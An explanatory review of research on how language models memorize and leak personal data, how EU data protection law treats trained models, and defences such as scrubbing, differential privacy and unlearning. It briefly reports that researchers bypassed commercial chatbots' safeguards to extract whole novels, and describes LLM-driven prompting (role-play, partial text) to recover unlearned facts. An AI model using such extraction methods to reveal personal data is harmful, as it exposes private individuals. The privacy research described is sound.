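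Chat formatting had a much larger effect than any preceding document. When the researchers put the prefix in a user's message and the model had to continue it in its reply, measured memorization fell substantially in all three models. The passage was continuous in training, but the chat format splits it with a marker for the assistant's turn. The drop is therefore evidence that the format interferes with recall, not that the weights hold less information about the passage.

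## What do deployed chatbots reveal about real people, and how does data protection law treat it?

Companies that run commercial chatbots rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can usually test only what the chatbot outputs. Such tests have recovered long passages from well-known books, but most of the correct details they produced about ordinary people were ones a model could guess from a name. These results matter under European law, where a model's legal status depends partly on how likely someone is to extract personal data from it.

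### What a model associates with a name

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, tested eight models on 50 attributes, from eye colour to criminal convictions. Five were commercial (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3 and Cohere Command A) and three were small open models (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B).

The researchers first compared 100 famous people with 100 invented names. They measured confidence by how closely a model's answers to differently worded prompts agreed. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people. The large models' average accuracy score for famous people was 0.48 out of 1, compared with 0.22 for the small models. The commercial models' accuracy on public figures' religion, party membership and sexual orientation often exceeded 80%.

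The models' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Many models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number, sometimes with high confidence and even for people who did not exist.

The researchers then recruited 458 residents of the European Union. Of these, 155 answered a survey, and 303 each chose three attributes and used a tool to check what GPT-4o associated with their names. The participants judged 45% of the model's top guesses correct. The table shows some of the results.

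| Attribute | People who chose it | Top guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Residence | 24 | 29% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% |

Staufer and Morehouse emphasise that GPT-4o was at least 60% accurate on 11 of the 50 attributes, but two of those 11 results come from very few people. The model was right about the number of people the participant had killed for seven of eight participants, and about awards received for two of three.

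The survey participants were most worried about a model producing their phone number, residence or medical condition. Hardly anyone who used the tool tested a phone number or medical condition, so the zeros in those rows are weak evidence about the risk.

### Was it memory or a guess from the name?

The attributes at the top of the table have few possible values or are easy to infer from a name. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who did not. This suggests that inference from names explains much of the results.

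Staufer and Morehouse give two reasons to think it does not explain everything. First, accuracy was 60.8% for details that participants had seen or put online, and 32.2% for other details. However, the two groups contain different attributes. Sex, which is easy to guess, was often online, while weight, which is hard to guess, seldom was. Some attributes also go against the pattern. Participants had seen or posted their occupation online in 83% of cases, but the model was right only 7% of the time. Eye colour was online in only a third of cases, yet the model was right in 72%.

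The second reason is that GPT-4o was fairly accurate even for less common traits, such as blue eyes, which it would have got wrong if it had always guessed the most common colour. But some prompts contained the first two letters of the true answer, while others contained random pairs of letters. The random pairs always included a vowel, so "bl" could appear only if the true answer began with it. The model could therefore have completed "bl" to "blue" without associating the colour with the person. The researchers subtracted the scores for the same statements about an unnamed person, which should reduce this effect. But their ranking gave more weight to how often an answer appeared than to its probability, so the correction may be incomplete.

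The dates of birth of famous people are better evidence of training on the facts themselves. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were right at least 83% of the time, and the researchers put the chance of guessing a full date at less than 1 in 35,000. That comparison is too generous, because their method tended to shorten dates and could count a partial answer as correct. Even so, a model is unlikely to do this well on so many people without having seen their dates. Since these dates appear on many web pages, the result does not show that the model memorized any particular page.

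The invented names served as a control for confidence, but they can't show how accurate guessing would be because a person who does not exist has no true eye colour. A stronger test would use real people with similar names whose details were not in the training data, but outsiders have no reliable way to identify such people for a commercial model. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues acknowledge in a follow-up, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026), that nobody can distinguish memorization, inference and a common default from the output alone.

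The results may also differ from what people see in everyday use. The researchers reached GPT-4o through its programming interface, which has fewer filters than the consumer chatbot. But they supplied only a name, and adding a city or employer would probably help the model identify the right person.

### Long passages from commercial models

Evidence of recall is much stronger for books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 and measured how much of each book the models reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. The best results for the first Harry Potter novel were as follows.

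| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Nobody could infer most of a novel from its opening lines, so the models' weights must have held the text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 produced it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, while the other two models did so without this step. The researchers used different settings for each model, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models by how much they leak. Most of their experiments on other books recovered 10% or less of the text, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of four books.

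Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The method still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period, so safeguards on a deployed chatbot don't guarantee that memorized text will stay hidden. But the researchers did not test personal data. A famous novel exists in many copies and is widely quoted, so the result is weak evidence that a chatbot would reveal a phone number that appeared on one web page.

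### Conversations with booking bots

Personal details are more common in the data used to train task bots, which handle jobs such as restaurant and hotel bookings. During a conversation, the bot keeps a structured summary of what the user wants, which might include a restaurant, a time, the number of guests and a phone number. These summaries are training targets, so the model learns to generate them.

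Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, tried to recover the summaries without the conversations behind them. They generated many candidates, ranked them by how likely each was to come from the training data, and checked the top 100. The table shows their highest precision, which is the share of those 100 candidates that were in the training data.

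| What the tester already had | Single details | Whole summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the summary | 67% | 26% |
| Part of the summary | 100% | Over 70% |

The second row is close to a redacted query, and the large improvement fits the earlier finding that a more specific cue makes recall easier. But these are best cases among the highest-ranked candidates, so they don't measure the chance of recovering a particular customer's booking. A food type such as "Italian" could also match the training data by chance, and would reveal little about anyone. Matches on whole summaries are more revealing because they connect several details.

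The tester also needs the model's probabilities and the internal summary, whereas a customer normally sees only the bot's reply. The researchers argue that an insider or outside contractor might have part of a summary.

This result differs from the experiments on visible codes, in which models hardly memorized a code they could copy during training, even though a booking bot can also copy details from the conversation. One likely reason is repetition. The bot updates its summary after each turn, so a single conversation can train it on the same details several times. The researchers also found that this repetition increased memorization.

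They also state that the bots do not memorize users' messages at all, because the models are never trained to predict them. That is too strong, since Ju and colleagues found traces of usernames that appeared only in the input. In any case, much of the important information in a user's message also appears in the summary.

### Is memorization the wrong thing to worry about?

Mireshghallah and Li argue that researchers focus too much on memorization. To support this, they divide privacy incidents into five types, only one of which involves a model reproducing its training data. Another is the exposure of chats through the company that holds them. For example, they report that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok became accessible through public links, so people could read them without extracting anything from a model.

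The other three types involve what a system does with information it is given or can find. An agent, a system that carries out tasks using other software, may pass on private documents. A model may infer someone's location from a photograph that seems anonymous. A search tool may gather scattered facts about a person into a profile. A model can do all of this without having memorized anything about the person.

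Mireshghallah and Li also criticise how companies collect data. When they wrote in 2025, the major providers trained on consumers' conversations unless users opted out, and rating a reply could make the whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. Anthropic had just extended its retention period from 30 days to five years for people who did not opt out.

These examples support the objection better than the count of research papers does. The count combines papers on memorization with papers on cryptographic protection of chats, and the number of papers on a subject does not measure how much harm it causes.

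Measuring memorization is still worthwhile. A company that trains on more conversations gives its models more private details to memorize, and memorized text can remain in a model after the original is deleted. In Europe, regulators also need evidence about extraction to decide which legal duties apply to the model itself.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It requires organisations to have a legal basis for using such data, and gives people rights to see, correct and sometimes erase it. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so if a trained model is anonymous, these duties do not apply to the model, though they still apply to personal data that users enter later.

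In September 2024 Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national authorities, whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The EDPB answered no in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), because a model's parameters can retain information from the training data even though they look nothing like the original records. It said authorities should therefore decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

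For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must both be insignificant:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

The assessment covers all the means the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the training data, how the company releases the model, the cost and time required, current technology, and any additional information someone might have. The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the data, not just low on average. A model designed to provide personal data from its training set can't count as anonymous.

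The EDPB also considered models trained unlawfully on personal data. If such a model still contains that data, another company that deploys it should make appropriate checks on how the developer obtained the data. If the developer has since made the model anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the earlier violation should not make its later use unlawful.

### Hamburg's opposing view

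Five months before the opinion, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) had argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that language models do not store personal data. Its first argument is that models split names into tokens that could each appear in many other words. The name Mia Müller, for example, might become "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". According to the authority, training turns texts into general patterns among these tokens, and references to particular people are lost. It contrasts this with cases in which the EU's highest court had treated vehicle identification numbers and IP addresses as personal data because they serve to identify a particular car or device.

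This argument fails for memorized records. The digits in a phone number also appear in many other numbers, but their order and their link to a name make the number personal. The experiments with hidden codes showed that weights can store such a link.

The authority's second argument is that extraction may require disproportionate effort or even break German law, so it would not count as a means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The authority notes that an output can match the training data by coincidence, and that a tester usually needs the original data to rule this out. This argument is better than the first, especially when an outsider has no information about the person, but it is weaker when the outsider has most of the record and can check an answer elsewhere.

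The practical difference is smaller than it first appears, because the HmbBfDI accepts that training on personal data must comply with the GDPR and that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs. But it holds that these rights don't extend to the stored model, and that a company can lawfully use a model even if another company trained it unlawfully. Denmark's data protection authority had also concluded that models contain no personal data, comparing them to statistical reports.

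Other commentators disagree. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model that memorizes personal information could itself be personal data, even if the information was already public. The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a middle position, treating the prompt as the means of identification, so a model's legal status depends on how likely people are to use such a prompt with a given application. The same weights could therefore have a different status in a public chatbot than in a tool that only sorts invoices.

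### Rulings and reform since the opinion

In May 2025 a German court allowed Meta to train AI on public profile data, according to a timeline by the trade publication PPC Land (2026). The court accepted the company's legitimate interest as a legal basis. The ruling concerns training, and a lawfully trained model can still contain personal data. Courts have disagreed on a related copyright question. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) reports that a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy.

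The law may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). According to press coverage collected in *Europe Scaling Back GDPR and AI Laws* (Tsai, 2025), the package would let companies use personal data to train AI if they met the GDPR's other requirements. The campaign group noyb objected that a leaked draft would also change the definition of personal data.

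On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position. According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, it would keep the existing definition but make it easier to train AI on personal data. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes the result as more AI training and less data protection, and noyb, in *AI*, criticises it for creating "massive loopholes". The member states still had to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament.

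If the definition remains, the question of whether a model is anonymous will still arise. Wider permission to train could make it arise more often, because more models would contain personal data that their developers had used lawfully.

### How the choice of test affects the legal answer

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", so the outcome depends heavily on how a company or regulator measures the likelihood. If a model has a 0.1% chance of producing someone's phone number in each answer, a test with greedy decoding would probably miss the leak, but 1,000 sampled answers would have a 63% chance of including the number. The board explicitly includes probabilistic extraction, so a single failed attempt is poor evidence of anonymity. But the effort needed to recognise the right number among the wrong ones also counts in the assessment.

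Testing a random sample of people also cannot show on its own that the likelihood is insignificant for every person, as it must be. Suppose a company tests 300 randomly chosen people from its training data and recovers nothing about any of them. If q is the share of people whose details the test could recover, the chance of this result is (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when q is 1%. The company could therefore be fairly confident that q is below 1%, but a dataset of a million people could still include up to 10,000 whose details might come out. The company would need other evidence, such as tests aimed at the most exposed records.

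A complainant who cites GPT-4o's 72% accuracy on eye colour as proof that the model contains personal data needs a control. If the model did equally well on matched people who were not in its training data, that figure would be no evidence of memorization. A company might rely on a test for memorization so strict that it misses many real cases. Because the company has to demonstrate anonymity, such a test should not be enough on its own.

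It is less clear whether the source of an answer matters when someone gets it by querying a model. In one passage, the EDPB asks for evidence that no output relates to people whose data the developer used for training. Read literally, this could cover a correct guess about one of them. Staufer and Morehouse propose treating any consistent output about an identifiable person as personal data, whether it is true or false and whether the model memorized or inferred it. Under that rule, a person could ask for a false statement to be corrected without first proving where it came from, though a control would still help establish what the model holds.

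Whether a test is realistic also depends on what the tester already knows. Querying a model with redacted text may be a realistic way to identify someone when a court has published the judgment with only the names removed, because anyone can get the remaining text. It is less realistic for a private medical letter, unless a redacted copy has circulated. A regulator who tests both models with only a person's name could miss the risk from the judgment, while one who tests both with nearly complete records could overstate the risk from the letter.

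## What reduces the leakage, and at what cost?

A developer can remove personal data before training, limit how much the model learns from each record, or change the model after training. The first two approaches reduce what the weights hold. Changing a trained model often leaves the information in place and only makes it harder to extract, so a defence that works against one prompt may fail against another.

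### Scrubbing the training data

Scrubbing software looks for personal data in a collection and replaces what it finds with a mask. If it masks every copy of a phone number before training, the model can't memorize the number. Lukas and colleagues tested the method on European Court of Human Rights judgments. GPT-2 Large generated 23% of the names in the training data after fine-tuning on the original text, and 0% after fine-tuning on scrubbed text. After scrubbing, the researchers could identify a missing name from 100 candidates only 1% of the time, no better than guessing.

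These results make scrubbing look better than it is, because the researchers used the same software to scrub the text and to look for leaks. If it missed a name in a judgment, it could easily miss that name in the model's output. Lukas and colleagues cite a clinical test in which a detector found 97% of names but only 80% of care unit numbers. At those rates, scrubbing a collection with 10,000 of each would miss 300 names and 2,000 unit numbers. Standard detectors also overlook identifying details that follow no set form, such as a description of someone's appearance.

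Scrubbing also made the model worse at predicting text, with a perplexity of 16 on unseen judgments, compared with 9 for the ordinary model. Some of that loss is unavoidable, since a model that never gives out personal data can't predict it. When the researchers masked the personal data in the ordinary model's output, its perplexity rose to 14. Replacing each name with a consistent pseudonym preserves more information, because the model can still learn who did what. But someone who works out who a pseudonym refers to can then link that person to everything written about them in the text.

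The protection from scrubbing depends on which copy of the documents the model trains on. If an organisation trains on the originals and publishes a scrubbed version, people can prompt the model with the published text to try to recover the masked details. Meng and colleagues restored between 11% and 33% of these details, depending on the model and the collection, though some of their correct answers may have been guesses.

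### Removing repeated text

Deduplication removes repeated passages from the training data, because an early finding was that models reproduce repeated text more often than unique text. Its benefit depends on how leakage grows with the number of copies. If the two are proportional, as Lukas and colleagues found for names, reducing ten copies to one cuts leakage by 90%. If leakage grows faster, the reduction is larger. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write computer code, reports that early experiments confirmed the benefit but later ones still found substantial memorization after deduplication.

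Deduplication can't help with a detail that appears only once, like some of the answers that Donut memorized from scanned pages. It can also miss a repeated detail, such as a phone number in the signature of a hundred different emails, because the emails themselves aren't duplicates. And because deduplication happens before training, a company that discovers the repetition later has to train the model again.

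### Differential privacy

Differential privacy leaves the text as it is and limits how much training can learn from any one record. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes O,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose a model trained without someone's record has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a sentence with that person's four-digit code. At ε = 8, training on the record could multiply that chance by up to e^8 (about 2,981), raising it to about 30%, plus δ. At ε = 2, the limit would be about 0.07%, plus δ. Actual leakage can be far below these limits, so researchers also measure it.

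The usual method changes each training update in two steps. For every example in a batch, the software computes a gradient, which describes how the weights should change to reduce the loss on that example. It then shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length and adds random noise to the total:

update = (1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

Here B is the number of examples, gᵢ is the gradient for example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and C is the maximum length. Lukas and colleagues set C to 1, so a gradient of length 0.5 stays the same, while one of length 20, perhaps from an email with an unfamiliar phone number, shrinks to length 1. The noise then hides much of what remains. A pattern that thousands of examples share, such as a rule of grammar, adds up across many updates, so the noise doesn't hide it.

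The table shows how this affected GPT-2 Large at ε = 8. The first three rows show the share of training names that appeared in generated text. The other rows show how often the researchers identified a masked name among 100 candidates.

| Test | Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Court cases | 23.0% | 3.0% |
| Extraction | Enron emails | 7.2% | 2.3% |
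| Extraction | Health reviews | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 candidates | Court cases | 70.1% | 8.3% |
| 100 candidates | Enron emails | 50.5% | 3.8% |
| 100 candidates | Health reviews | 28.3% | 4.3% |

The remaining 3% for court cases may include many lucky guesses. The rate rose with model size under ordinary fine-tuning, but with differential privacy it was about 3% for all three models tested. Only about 3% of the names the private models generated were in the training data. Still, 8.3% with 100 candidates is well above chance, so either the text contained clues or the model had retained some information.

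The ordinary models sometimes revealed names that appeared only once in the training data, but the private models never did. The private model trained on the Enron emails also revealed no real phone numbers, but it did reveal some email addresses, which are easier to infer from a name.

Differential privacy raised perplexity on the court cases from 9 to 14. Adding scrubbing raised it to 16, the same as scrubbing alone, and reduced extraction to 0%, measured with the same software. A test for which judgments had been in the training data scored 0.5, no better than guessing, on the model with both protections and 0.82 on the model with only scrubbing.

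Differential privacy protects a fact less well if the fact appears in several records. In an example from Lukas and colleagues, a message saying that Jane Doe has cancer circulates within a small group, and each person's message counts as a separate record. The guarantee limits what the model learns from any one message, but the model can still learn the diagnosis from all of them together. For *k* records, the factor in the guarantee is e^(kε) instead of e^ε. At ε = 8, two records raise it from about 3,000 to about 8.9 million, which puts no useful limit on the leakage of a four-digit code. A developer can treat everything one user wrote as a single record, but that doesn't cover what other people wrote about the user. Protecting whole groups would require knowing who belongs to them and usually adding much more noise.

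### Private training from the start

Most work on differential privacy in language models has applied it to fine-tuning, which protects the fine-tuning records but not personal data that the model memorized in pretraining. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) applied it to all of pretraining, using the same data mixture as Gemma 2. With 1 billion parameters, it was the largest openly available model trained entirely this way at the time of its release, though it was an eighth of the size of Llama 3.1 8B. It shows that private pretraining is feasible on general data, but the guarantee covers each training record separately, so it still doesn't protect a phone number copied across many web pages.

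### Leaving some words out of the loss

The goldfish loss, introduced in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!* (2024), prevents a model from learning every word of a passage. It leaves some tokens out of the training loss:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where Gᵢ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. The model still reads the omitted tokens, so they help it predict later ones, but it gets no practice at predicting them in that passage. When it tries to recite the passage, it has to guess each omitted token from general knowledge, and a wrong guess can lead it away from the original. The method always omits the same tokens from a given passage. If it chose new ones at random each time, a model that saw the passage repeatedly would eventually learn them all.

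Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.99 to each token it has practised and 0.5 to each omitted one. With no omissions, its chance of reproducing a 48-token passage is 0.99⁴⁸, or 62%. If the loss leaves out every fourth token, the chance is

0.99³⁶ × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.00017

or about 1 in 5,900.

*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the method on models with up to 8 billion parameters, omitting 2% of tokens. The researchers repeated books in the training data, then scored how closely each model's continuation of a passage matched the real text, from 0 to 1. After 128 repetitions, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model scored above 0.95 on most passages, while the models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models did about as well as the ordinary ones on standard benchmarks.

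This is strong evidence for long passages but much weaker evidence for short details. If the loss omits a random 2% of tokens, a four-token phone extension has a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of losing none. If it omits one token in four, the chance is still 32%. When the loss does omit one digit, a tester who recovers the others has only ten possibilities to try. A developer could instead leave every digit of a phone number out of the loss, but would first have to find the numbers, and so would miss the same ones as scrubbing.

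### Training a model to say that the answer is missing

A developer can also train a model to indicate when the answer is missing from the prompt. For each training example, Pinto and colleagues added a copy with the answer erased from the page and "answer not present" as the training target. They compared this with two simpler defences: rewording each question before it reaches the model, and adding a random six-character string to the question. The table shows how many memorized answers each model still revealed, with the change in its standard accuracy score on new documents in brackets.

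| Defence | Donut | Pix2Struct, smaller | Pix2Struct, larger | PaLI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 38 (−3.4) | 40 (−2.9) | 37 (−2.6) | 4 (−3.7) |
| Random string before the question | 34 (−3.1) | 35 (−1.9) | 33 (−2.0) | 3 (−3.2) |
| Random string after the question | 26 (−12.5) | 28 (−12.9) | 25 (−13.8) | 9 (−8.1) |
| "Answer not present" training | 2 (+1.2) | 0 (+3.4) | 0 (+2.1) | 0 (+1.5) |

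Without a defence, Donut revealed 63 answers. Abstention training nearly eliminated these leaks, and it also worked when the researchers reworded the question or altered the page. Accuracy probably improved because the erased copies taught the models to check the page before answering.

The method's main drawback is that it requires a second copy of every training example. The developer also has to know where each answer is, which is easy for questions about a page but harder for ordinary text, where any word might be sensitive. The method may also leave the answers in the weights, since it trains the model to respond differently to pages with gaps. Pinto and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated prompt might still extract the answers.

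Pinto and colleagues also raise a hypothetical risk. If the model tends to respond "answer not present" to erased pages from its training data, that response could reveal that a particular document was in the data. A developer could test for this by comparing the model's refusal rate on erased training pages with its rate on similar pages it had never seen. The risk matters most when a document's presence is itself sensitive, as with a collection of cancer patients' letters. Pinto and colleagues consider differential privacy the obvious remedy, but expect it to be difficult to use without losing accuracy in models that process both images and text.

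### Comparing defences on hospital letters

Szep and colleagues compared four defences on the German discharge summaries, in which names appeared in the input but not in the intended output. They trained one set of models with differential privacy. For another, they used preference training: they gave a fine-tuned model pairs of passages, with personal data masked in one and visible in the other, and trained it to prefer the masked version.

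The third defence, an unlearning method called UnDial, lowers the model's own scores for the tokens it should forget, then trains the model to match the adjusted probabilities. The researchers applied it to about a fifth of the names and tested it on others, so they measured whether the effect spread. The fourth, regularization, alternated a similar step with ordinary fine-tuning.

The table shows how many correct names the models produced when given the preceding text and the name's first letter, with the number of unique names in brackets. The task score measures how well the models drafted follow-up plans. The fine-tuned results for the smaller model are averages over several training runs, while the other results come from single runs.

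| Training | Names, Llama 3.2 1B | Task score | Names, Llama 3.1 8B | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 25 (15) | 0.52 | 83 (41) | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.6 (14.0) | 0.72 | 48 (29) | 0.74 |
| Differential privacy | 27.3 (13.0) | 0.70 | 50 (29) | 0.72 |
| Unlearning | 29.0 (13.8) | 0.70 | 51 (22) | 0.64 |
| Preference training | 31.0 (13.0) | 0.72 | 3 (3) | 0.70 |

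Szep and colleagues conclude that even the best defence reduced direct memorization by only about 40%, from 45.6 to 27.3 names in the smaller model. But the 45.6 average, for ordinary fine-tuning, includes one unusual run with 91 correct names. Without that run, the average would be about 34 and the reduction about 20%. The number of unique names hardly changed under any defence. The model had also produced 25 correct names before it was trained on any of the letters, so most of the 27 that remained may have been guesses, which no defence against memorization would remove.

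Preference training had a much greater effect on the larger model, cutting correct names from 48 to 3. But that model had guessed 83 names correctly before fine-tuning, so preference training must have suppressed its guesses as well as anything it had memorized from the letters. It probably made the model less likely to give names at all. That would protect patients from this kind of prompt, but it is weak evidence that the weights no longer held the names.

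The ranking of the defences also changed with the test. When the researchers sampled 32 outputs per prompt from the smaller model, without the first-letter hint, the model trained with differential privacy produced more correct names (91) than the ordinary one (71). Unlearning and preference training reduced the number to 43 and 42. But when the researchers used greedy decoding and counted matches with any name in the collection, differential privacy was clearly the best defence, with an average of 273 unique names compared with over 1,000 for every other method. Regularization increased the leakage in a single run, where the model produced 6,841 correct names (142 unique), compared with 91 (15 unique) after ordinary fine-tuning.

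The loss in task performance also varied widely. On the discharge summaries, differential privacy lowered the task score by only about 0.02. On the much smaller collection of pathology reports, it lowered the score from 0.86 to 0.55, probably because a pattern needs many examples to stand out from the noise. On the synthetic financial documents, it reduced accuracy from 87% to 75% at ε = 6 but barely changed the number of correct names, from 3,601 to 3,563. Preference training lowered accuracy on those documents to 79% and the number of correct names to 2,616. Combining the two methods on the discharge summaries gave no clear improvement over differential privacy alone.

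### Unlearning

If someone asks a company to delete their data after training has finished, the surest response is to retrain the model without it, although removing some people's data can expose other people's. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen the data. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that this takes about a minute and a half on one processor, compared with 900 to 1,800 days for retraining.

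The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to increase the loss on the text to forget. Too much of this makes the model worse at everything else. Chu and colleagues limited the damage by targeting only the sensitive part of each text, such as a password inside a computer program. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this reduced measured memorization of the targeted data by 93.89%, kept 99% of the model's performance, and took an average of 47 seconds per item. But even after a large drop on one measure, a different prompt might still extract the data.

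*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested four methods of making a model forget training data. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, then used the methods to make it forget two of those authors. NPO and SimNPO penalise the original answers, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternatives. RMU disrupts the model's internal vectors for the targeted facts.

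A second language model then wrote prompts to recover the 40 forgotten answers and revised those that failed. It used eight kinds of prompt, including role-play, multiple-choice questions and partial text to complete. A third model judged whether each response revealed the answer. The standard score in the table measures how closely the tested model resembles one that never trained on the two authors, where 1 is best.

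| Method | Standard score | Recovery, all prompts | Recovery, text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 75.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 95.0% |

The recovery rate without unlearning was 87.5%, so the methods made little difference. Microsoft Research's summary of the study, *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026), describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery. The highest recovery rate after unlearning, 84.3%, was for RMU, which also had the worst standard score for forgetting. But about three quarters of the answers were still recoverable after SimNPO, which had an almost perfect standard score.

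Those percentages probably overstate how much the model remembered. The judge scored each response from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a success. When a person checked ten of the judge's decisions, seven were right. The judge had counted two wrong answers as leaks and missed one real leak. Some answers were also easy to guess. In one published example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti. The right control for such guesses would be a model that had never trained on the two authors, tested with the same prompts and number of attempts. The comparison with the model before unlearning is good evidence that unlearning blocked few of these prompts, but it can't distinguish recall from guessing.

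The kind of prompt mattered too. Multiple-choice questions had success rates of only 45% to 70%. When Gupta and colleagues translated the original questions into seven languages without special framing, only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks. They measured leakage differently in that test, so the difference can't be attributed to the prompts alone.

### How forgotten facts come back

Personal details can survive unlearning even when the model no longer outputs them. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered 97% of supposedly forgotten postcodes by looking at the model's scores for possible next tokens and choosing only among those relevant to a postcode. Unlearning had made some other response more likely, but the true tokens still ranked highest among the relevant ones. This resembles the hidden codes that had high exposure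 but did not appear under greedy decoding. The method requires access to the model's scores, which chatbot users may not have.

A question can also get at a fact indirectly. If a model has unlearned where someone works, a tester might ask which city that person's employer has its headquarters in. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five unlearning methods on most of the models tested, questions linking several facts often recovered more than simple questions did. A developer who tests only with simple questions could therefore miss much of the information that remains.

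Another test is to train the model a little more and check whether the forgotten facts return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applied this test to hazardous technical knowledge. The models that seemed to have forgotten the most beforehand often recovered the most. Two models based on Zephyr-7B had scored close to chance on questions about the forgotten material, but their accuracy rose by about 27 and 28 percentage points after the extra training. The study did not cover personal data, and only someone able to train the model could exploit this weakness.

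The extra training in such a test must not teach the answers again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) therefore retrained models on some of the facts the models had been trained to forget and tested them on others. If the facts are unrelated, like different people's birthdays, learning some gives no information about the rest, so a correct answer must come from something still in the weights.

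Unlearning did better in one version of this test. One of the four datasets consisted of random birthdays, but it originally listed more than one for some people by mistake. A correction to *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* reports that, once the researchers fixed the error, they could no longer recover the birthdays after unlearning. This result is encouraging because random birthdays resemble personal data more than hazardous knowledge does. But the models had learned the birthdays through brief fine-tuning, and the researchers suspect that such facts may be unusually easy to remove. A real phone number memorized in pretraining might be harder to remove.

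Newer methods try to block recovery from the start. *Cascade* (2026) reduced a measure of text extraction to 0.071, the lowest of the practical methods it compared, while keeping the model usable. To know how much of that score reflects memorization, a developer would need to compare it with the score of a model that never saw the text.
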